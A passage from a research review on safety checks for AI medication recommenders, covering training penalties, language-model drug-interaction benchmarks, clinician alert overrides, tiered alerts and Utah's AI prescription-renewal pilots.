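A penalty on probabilities can fall without any change in what the system recommends. If heparin's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6, SafeDrug's loss improves, but with a threshold of 0.5 the patient still gets heparin. Li and colleagues, whose system is called EviDrug, address this by measuring the finished lists. During each pass through the training data, the model trains against a smooth penalty with a fixed weight λ. After the pass, the program applies the threshold, counts the interactions in the resulting lists and changes the weight:

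λ(next) = λ + η (r − ε)

Here r is the interaction rate in the lists for a fixed set of training cases, ε is a target 10% below the rate at the start of this stage, and η sets how fast the weight changes. The weight rises when r is above ε and falls when r is below it, but never goes below zero.

Li and colleagues compared this rule with fixed weights, starting from the same model each time.

| Pairwise DDI rate | MIMIC-IV | NWICU | SICdb |
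|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.74% | 11.27% | 12.60% |
| Fixed weight of 0.05 | 5.28% | 10.10% | 12.02% |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 4.91% | 10.28% | 11.79% |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 5.95% | 11.70% | 12.89% |
| Adjusted weight (EviDrug) | 5.22% | 10.43% | 11.81% |

Compared with no penalty, the adjusted weight cut interactions by 6% to 9% and changed F1 by less than 0.003. But a fixed weight of 0.1 did at least as well on all three datasets, with nearly the same F1, so the experiment provides no evidence that adjusting the weight works better than a well-chosen fixed weight.

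Adjusting the weight may protect a developer from choosing a poor starting weight. With the weight fixed at 1, no trained version met Li and colleagues' limits on lost accuracy and changed list length, so the selection rule defaulted to the starting model in all nine runs. The adjusted weight also started at 1 but recovered.

Even with the penalty, long lists contain many interactions. Among 13,608 MIMIC-IV patients who had at least 11 drugs on their previous prescription, EviDrug proposed an average of 27.8 drugs with 29.3 interacting pairs.

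### What language models miss

A developer who trusts a model's judgement needs to know how often the model recognises a risk. RxSafeBench, a benchmark by Zhao, Xu and colleagues, tests this with 2,443 simulated consultations, 1,063 involving a contraindication and 1,380 involving a drug interaction. After each consultation, the model chooses among three drugs: one that doesn't treat the complaint, one that treats it but is unsafe for this patient, and one that treats it safely. Random guessing would score 33%.

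| Correct answers | Contraindications | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.27% | 38.12% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 45.98% | 27.10% |
| GPT-4 | 42.90% | 30.36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.60% | 22.27% |
| Average of all eight models | 44.17% | 28.18% |

The models' average score on interactions is below the 33% expected from guessing, so they favour a wrong answer. They probably choose the unsafe drug because it suits the patient's complaint.

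Zhao, Xu and colleagues conclude that models perform worst when the conversation implies a risk without stating it. Their results don't test this directly, because scores are split by type of risk and hospital department, not by whether the risk was stated or implied. The benchmark also has weaknesses as a test of knowledge. Llama-3.1-70B scored ten points lower on contraindications than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which is hard to explain by a difference in knowledge. The "safe" answers also depend on a database that may be incomplete.

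Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, tested GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and LLaMA3-70B on cleaner questions. They wrote 250 scenarios for each of three tasks, with severity categories from Lexicomp's drug reference, and three clinical pharmacists reviewed each scenario.

| Task | Result across the three models |
|---|---|
| Judge whether a stated severity category is right for a pair of drugs | Recall of 38% to 62% |
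| Say which of two drugs interacts with a third | 82% to 87% correct |
| Find the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs | 69% to 80% correct |

The last task is closest to checking a prescription. The models missed 19% to 26% of the pairs that Lexicomp says to avoid altogether. (The paper's discussion gives 24% to 30%, which doesn't match its results.) They did worst on moderate interactions that call only for monitoring. Real prescriptions are harder to check, since hospital patients often take seven to fifteen drugs and may have several interacting pairs.

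The low severity scores are partly due to the reference used for scoring. Professional databases often disagree about severity, so a model that had learned Micromedex's ratings would lose points here. Blotske and colleagues point out that ordinary interaction software finds every interaction in its own database. This is true by design and is the main advantage of a lookup. The software should find a listed pair on every run, whereas the models' answers often changed between runs.

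*Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (Chase, Most and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude-2 and Llama-2 in autumn 2023 on writing drug plans for seven invented intensive-care patients. Seven critical-care pharmacists reviewed every plan and reported a potentially life-threatening recommendation in 16% of their reviews of GPT-4's plans and 57% of their reviews of Claude-2's. For a patient with raised pressure in the skull, one model recommended 250 millilitres of very concentrated salt solution instead of the usual 30 or so. A table of drug pairs and diagnoses would not have caught this error, because the drug was right for the condition.

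All these models are now several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more recently, though their tests measure the drugs a model proposes, not its knowledge. With a plain prompt on MIMIC-IV, GPT-5.2 had a DDI-B of 0.7218. A list as long as GPT-5.2's would score about 0.5 if its drugs interacted as often as those the doctors chose. By this estimate, GPT-5.2's proposals interact more often than doctors' prescriptions, while SafeDrug's interact less often. After adjusting for list length, however, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed contraindicated drugs only slightly more often than the doctors did.

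A model can have a high interaction score even if it can identify the interactions. For example, it may identify the interaction between heparin and aspirin but propose both because the patient has had a heart attack. Knowledge tests and prescription tests therefore measure different failures. A filter helps most when the model has missed a risk, and much less when it has accounted for the risk and recommended the drugs anyway.

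### Arguments for a separate check

Training limits interactions only on average. In Lv and colleagues' test on MIMIC-IV, SafeDrug's typical list had about 12 drugs, and roughly five of its about 70 drug pairs interacted. The training loss kept that number low across thousands of patients, but it gives no assurance about which interacting pairs a particular patient will get. Only a fixed rule applied to the finished list can give that assurance, so this argument doesn't support filters like SafeRx-Agent's, where a language model makes the final decision.

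A hospital can also change a table without retraining a model. MIMIC-III's records end in 2012, four years before the FDA relaxed its advice on metformin in kidney disease. A recommender trained on those records learns from prescriptions written under the stricter advice, and it will keep following that advice until someone retrains it on newer data. Updating a table takes only a few edited cells. Most hospitals can't retrain a commercial language model.

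There is some evidence that trained recommenders become less accurate over time. Zhao, Fan and colleagues tested models trained on MIMIC-III on later patients from the same hospital, and the accuracy of every model fell, including LAMO's. The test did not measure safety, however, and tables built from old drug labels can also be out of date.

A lookup is also easier to audit. It can record the label and diagnosis code that led it to flag metformin, and a pharmacist can check both. A trained model gives only a changed score. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, EviDrug lowered the score of a group of anti-infectives from 0.411 to 0.240, below the 0.3 threshold, which removed the group from the list. A pharmacist can't tell from the score whether the interaction penalty or the patient's history caused the change. The lookup loses part of this advantage when a language model decides what to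 do about the flag, because the model's written reason may not be what produced the decision.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model checking its own work will repeat its own mistakes. SEMPA's critic needed DrugBank text to raise its objections, and GiantMed's revisions lowered the interaction rate only with a list of interactions. But PRISMATIC produced interaction-free prescriptions more often with its safety agent than without it, although that agent shares a base model with the one that writes the prescription. A second check by the same model can catch an oversight, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a label change after its training ended.

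### Replies from the other side

Lookup tables have gaps, and a language model that reads the full record could in principle detect a dangerous dose or an uncoded allergy that a lookup misses. Replacing the model's assessment with the table would be a mistake, and none of the systems in this report does that.

Filters also remove needed drugs, as the fall in SafeRx-Agent's recall showed. Training penalties reduce accuracy too, as SafeDrug's lower F1 shows, but a developer can choose a mild one. EviDrug reduced interactions by 9% on MIMIC-IV with almost no loss of F1. SafeRx-Agent's filter reduced GPT-5.2's interaction score much more, but mostly by shortening the lists, and F1 fell further. Because the reductions differ so much in size and the measures are of different kinds, these results can't show which method loses less accuracy for the same gain in safety.

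Better drug lists also give a filter fewer flags to resolve and fewer chances to delete the wrong drug. In Lv and colleagues' test on MIMIC-III, untrained Qwen3-8B proposed 35.53 drugs with a pairwise interaction rate of 8.67%, or about 53 interacting pairs per patient. SafeDrug proposed 19.23 drugs at 6.75%, or about 12 pairs. This is a good argument for training first, but checking afterwards is still necessary because those 12 pairs require a decision.

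Finally, models improve. GPT-4 proposed nearly four times as many drugs as doctors had prescribed, while GPT-5.2, in a different test, proposed about a quarter more than doctors had. A capable model can also consult the tables while choosing drugs. RareAgents did this, and with GPT-5.2 on MIMIC-IV its contraindication score almost matched SafeRx-Agent's score after filtering. If models become reliable at this, a final check will find fewer errors, but it would still be worth running because it uses few resources and doesn't depend on the model having consulted the tables.

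### Using both

Wang and colleagues' claim about generation has reasonable support. With plain prompts, their models proposed medication sets with more listed interactions than doctors' prescriptions had, and in GiantMed's results a language model added interactions until it was given a list of them. Wang and colleagues' claim about training isn't established. Their trained recommenders had no filter and produced much longer lists, and SafeDrug, by its own measure, had a lower interaction rate than the recorded prescriptions.

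The case for a separate check is stronger for contraindications than for interactions. SafeDrug, FLAME and EviDrug all penalise interacting pairs of drugs, but none penalises a drug for conflicting with a diagnosis. SafeRx-Agent's filter was also much better than random deletion would have been at removing contraindicated drugs, but mostly not at removing interactions.

A developer can combine these methods. Training can produce lists of a realistic length with a moderate interaction rate. A selection step can then enforce a limit on the whole set, as Agarwal and colleagues did with FLAME's trained scores. Finally, a lookup can catch contraindications, using fixed rules for the worst combinations and leaving a model or clinician to judge the rest.

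This combination would be simple to test directly, because Wang and colleagues already have SafeDrug's lists and a working filter. They could shorten the lists to the length of the recorded prescriptions, run the filter on them, and compare the results with equally long lists from GPT-5.2, with and without the filter. They would have to score all the lists against an interaction database that neither system had used.

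## Patient context, alerts and clinicians

An interaction table gives the same answer for every patient who takes a given pair of drugs, but the danger often depends on the dose, the timing, the length of treatment, and the patient's kidney and liver function. A model or clinician needs these facts to settle a doubtful flag. *A Clinical Pharmacy Service to Prevent Drug–Drug Interactions and Potentially Inappropriate Medication* (2025) describes a check of 97 older intermediate care patients at a regional hospital. On admission they had 481 interactions, about five each. The researchers classified 118 (25%) as clinically relevant, and eight of those as contraindicated.

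### Details that a table of pairs leaves out

Some interactions only require a change in timing. Calcium tablets bind levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, in the gut, so patients take the two at least four hours apart, and removing either drug would be a mistake. Other interactions last only as long as a short course of treatment. For example, doctors usually stop simvastatin while a patient takes clarithromycin and then restart it. A filter that returns one list for the whole hospital stay can't show that a drug should be paused and restarted.

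Weak kidneys or a damaged liver clear many drugs slowly, which can turn a mild interaction into a severe one. A contraindication table covers this only through diagnosis codes. In intensive care, kidney function can fall within a day, but hospitals assign these billing codes after the patient has left. The retrospective tests therefore gave their filters diagnosis codes that a live filter wouldn't yet have.

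Allergies would need their own table, and hospital allergy lists are often unreliable. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) counted 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Opioids caused the most alerts, and the most common reactions behind the overridden alerts were itching, rash and nausea. Itching and nausea are common side effects of opioids and are often not allergic. But prescribers also overrode 98.5% of the alerts for life-threatening reactions. A filter that copied the allergy list would therefore raise many false flags along with a few very important ones.

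### The same pair in two patients

Methotrexate and naproxen show how much these details matter. Rheumatologists give low weekly doses of methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, and many of their patients also take an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as naproxen. The kidneys clear methotrexate, and naproxen can slow them down. If methotrexate builds up, it can stop the bone marrow from making blood cells. Here are two invented patients:

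| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 48 | 79 |
| Methotrexate | 15 mg once a week | 15 mg once a week |
| Naproxen | 250 mg for a few days during a flare | 500 mg twice a day for months |
| Kidney function (eGFR) | 95, normal | 28, severely reduced |
| Folic acid, which reduces side effects | Yes | No |
| Last blood count | Three weeks ago | Eight months ago |
| Codes in the table | L04AX and M01AE | L04AX and M01AE |

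The first patient's treatment is ordinary practice, but the second patient is in danger and needs a different painkiller, an urgent blood count and a review of the methotrexate. The interaction table has a single entry covering both patients, so it flags both or neither. A contraindication table could distinguish them if someone had coded the second patient's kidney disease. No table of codes would catch another well-known error, taking the weekly methotrexate dose every day.

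### A language model reviewing NHS patients

A language model that reads the record could in principle tell these two patients apart. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of judgement on real patients, using gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The model received each patient's coded history in date order, without free-text notes or a drug reference, and had to list the medication problems and propose a specific action.

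The patients came from a database of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. The researchers picked 100 patients who had triggered a prescribing safety rule, such as one against giving beta blockers to people with asthma, and 100 similar patients who hadn't. They then added another 100 patients without a rule violation, half of whom the model had flagged. After they removed 23 cases with poor data, one experienced clinician graded the model's answer for each of the remaining 277.

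| Patients | Number |
|---|---|
| With a problem that needed action | 206 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 206 |
| Of these, with every problem correctly identified | 121 |
| Of these, with a correct action proposed | 71 |
| Without a problem that needed action | 71 |
| Of these, left alone by the model | 59 |

The model had a sensitivity of 100% for detecting that a patient had a problem. It got everything right for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), including 59 it correctly identified as having no problem. Among the 206 patients who had a problem, it found the right problems and the right action for 71 (34%).

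The 100% is probably too high, because the clinician saw the model's answer before judging the case and may have been influenced by it. When Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient, it flagged initially flagged patients again in 96.4% of runs, but left initially unflagged patients unflagged in only 62.9%. From these rates they estimated that the clinician's agreement with the model was inflated by at least 7.9 percentage points.

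They found 178 failures, of which 25 (14%) were factual errors. In three cases, for example, the model misstated what Monomil XL, a heart drug, contains. The other 153 were failures to apply knowledge to the patient:

- In 51, the model was too confident and usually acted before gathering information it needed.
- In 49, it applied a guideline that didn't suit the patient. It recommended restarting four heart drugs for a frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped them nine months earlier.
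- In 30, it misunderstood how British care works. A 56-year-old woman took two strengths of ramipril that added up to her intended dose, and the model advised stopping one as a duplicate.
- In 23, it had the right goal but an unsafe way of reaching it, such as stopping amitriptyline at once when the dose should come down gradually.

The prompt included a warning that doctors combine strengths on purpose and an instruction to consider end-of-life care. The model still made the mistakes, so adding an instruction to a filter's prompt doesn't ensure that the model will follow it. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt also required decisive action, which may have encouraged overconfidence.

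A clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would cause no harm if someone followed the advice without review, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. The one potentially severe case involved a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat who was taking verapamil. The drug is contraindicated in her kind of heart failure, and the model recommended stopping it immediately. But verapamil was also controlling her heart rate, so she needed a safer replacement before stopping it.

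### Consequences for a model that judges flags

The verapamil case closely resembles SafeRx-Agent's retain-or-remove step. A lookup would have correctly flagged the drug, and the model would then have had to choose between keeping a contraindicated drug and removing a needed one. The right response was to find out why she took it and arrange an alternative. A choice between keeping and deleting a drug code can't represent that, or a gradual dose reduction.

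The safety call in SafeRx-Agent also appears to give its model less information than Normand and colleagues gave theirs. Wang and colleagues used Gemma3-27B as one of the models for that call. It was the weakest of the four models in the NHS comparison, scoring 0.196 on an automated scale from 0 to 1, against 0.459 for gpt-oss-120b. All these models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Scores were also lower for patients who took more drugs, and hospital patients take many.

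Some of the NHS results support combining a lookup with a model. Of the 52 rule-based flags that the clinician confirmed, the model identified the specific problem in 43 and proposed a suitable action for 40. A lookup would have found the nine that the model missed, because rules had flagged them in the first place. If the model then handled those nine as well as it handled the others, the combined system would do better than the model alone.

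The lookup needs the model's judgement too, because the clinician rejected 22 of the 73 rule-based flags (30%). The rejection rate varied by rule. The clinician accepted all nine flags for an anti-inflammatory painkiller in a patient with a peptic ulcer, but only six of ten for a beta blocker in a patient with asthma and five of nine for an antipsychotic in a patient with dementia. The samples are small, but a builder could probably find out which flags are nearly always right and apply a fixed rule to those.

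### Pharmacists working with a model

A system could also give the model's findings to a pharmacist. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*. They wrote 40 fictional cases across 16 specialties and planted 91 prescribing errors, adapted from real ones recorded at a Singapore hospital. Six pharmacists from two hospitals each reviewed one set of cases with the model's comments and a different set without them, at least a day apart. A panel of experienced pharmacists and doctors had decided the correct answers.

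The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best of the five tested. Letting it search hospital guidelines and drug monographs didn't improve its accuracy, which was 49% with them and 51% without.

| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all errors caught | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Share of errors that could cause serious harm | About 44% | 52% | 66% |

(The 44% follows from the paper's statement that accuracy on serious errors rose 1.5-fold.) An answer counted as correct only if it named the drug and the problem, proposed an acceptable action and posed no risk to the patient.

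The overall differences between the three ways of working were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and with so few pharmacists in the study, they could be due to chance. The model also didn't help with every type of error. For wrong doses, one of the most common types, accuracy fell from 52% to 43% when pharmacists had its help. Interaction tables don't include doses, so a filter based on them and a model of this kind would both be weak at catching wrong doses, and the pharmacist might take the lack of a warning from the model to mean the dose is right. Ong and colleagues didn't compare the model with ordinary alert software, so it's unclear whether the model helps more than a lookup would.

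### How often clinicians override alerts

Hospital prescribing software has checked prescriptions for drug interactions for decades, and clinicians dismiss most of the warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that reviews 44 studies, reports an average override rate of 79.8% for interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

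Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) covers 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital, where doctors overrode 92.2% of them. The two most common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). So in about 60% of overrides, the doctor said they would follow the advice and keep both drugs. A filter that can only keep or delete a recommendation can't record that decision.

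Many overrides are hard to justify. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) examined more than 16,000 interaction alerts, of which prescribers overrode nearly 96%. Chart reviewers judged 45.4% of the overrides appropriate and found 5.1 adverse drug events per 100 overrides. Junior doctors in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described missing or skimming alerts, and some had seen patients receive drugs they were allergic to.

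Prescribers seem to accept alerts more often when they are based on a patient's own data. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings (63%). They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and about 96% otherwise, calculated from the paper's counts. Prescribers evidently take earlier use as a sign that the drug is safe, as SafeRx-Agent is instructed to do.

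The effect of interaction alerts on patients is uncertain. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) found only eight controlled studies, with 43,413 patients in total, for *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that a prescriber changed course, but the fall in harmful interactions was small and could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). A filter's better interaction scores in a retrospective test are therefore weak evidence that it will prevent injuries.

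### Whether severity tiers help

A severity label alone does little to stop prescribers from overriding alerts. In the study by Edrees and colleagues, prescribers overrode 87% of the high-priority alerts, and reviewers judged only 0.5% of these overrides appropriate.

Showing fewer alerts has better support. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, ran a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, five of which already used interaction alerts. The new software warned only about drug pairs considered high-risk in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk combinations that staff gave fell by 12% (adjusted; 95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). The trial abstract reports the drugs given but not injuries. The trial's patients are still the closest match to the intensive care patients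 in many of the MIMIC tests.

Tiered alerts also work when they require a response. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a year of prescriptions at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The hospital's rule-based software checks for all types of prescribing error and flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024.

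| Tier | What the doctor must do | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Change the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Change the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The tiers contain different errors, so the required response can't explain the whole difference. Doctors withdrew or changed 67.8% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency, compared with 1.7% of those flagged because the drug didn't match the recorded diagnosis.

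The same data show that a lookup can check dose if someone writes the rules. In April 2024, pharmacists corrected the dose rule for a nasal spray for children aged 3 to 11. Flags for that spray rose from 2–4 a month to 3,022 in May, and over the year the system stopped 85% of the prescriptions it flagged for this reason. For a drug with one common error, such a rule may be more useful than hundreds of extra interaction pairs.

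### A filter that flags many pairs

Wang and colleagues' table would flag about eleven interacting pairs for an average MIMIC-IV patient on nine drugs, or about 220 for a ward of 20 such patients. At ten seconds each, a doctor would need about 37 minutes to read them, and most would concern ordinary combinations. The override studies suggest that doctors would soon dismiss the flags routinely, including the few that mattered.

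Sending all the flags to a model spares the doctor from reviewing them, but it hides the model's decisions. A doctor who sees only the finished list may not notice that heparin is missing. The system could show each deleted drug and the reason it was removed. For GPT-5.2 on MIMIC-IV, that would be between two and three drugs per patient, which is a manageable number to review.

The tiers could allow a middle level between blocking a drug and letting it through. The system would require a reason for high-risk pairs like those in the Dutch trial, and handle milder ones without interrupting anyone, for example by adding a note about monitoring. The model would move a flag up or down a tier based on the patient's dose, kidney function and history, and could ask for that information when it is missing. Normand and colleagues similarly suggest letting models request more information.

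### Live systems and regulation

The Shanghai and Dutch systems are both rule-based live checks with published results. Normand and colleagues describe a trial of a language model by Korom and colleagues in 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi, where a system based on GPT-4o reviewed clinicians' work as they entered it in the patient's record. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with access to the system made 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Patient-reported outcomes differed little between the groups. Because the system reviewed clinicians' decisions, the trial doesn't test a filter on a model's own recommendations.

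*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers four pilots of AI prescribing in Utah, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August. Doctronic's 12-month agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy dates from January 2026 and lets its AI renew drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The platform also screens for drug interactions, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*.

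Renewals are easier to check with a lookup than new prescriptions, because a clinician has already chosen the drug. The main risk is that something has changed since then, such as the patient's kidney function or the drugs prescribed by other doctors. A commentator in Drug Topics (2026) notes that, unlike a pharmacist, Doctronic's AI can't measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

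In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter of concern about the state's pilot. The state replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should depend on access to the health record held by the patient's usual in-person provider. Without that record, a check can compare a drug only with conditions and drugs identified from other sources.

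State and federal law don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived those rules for the pilots, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.
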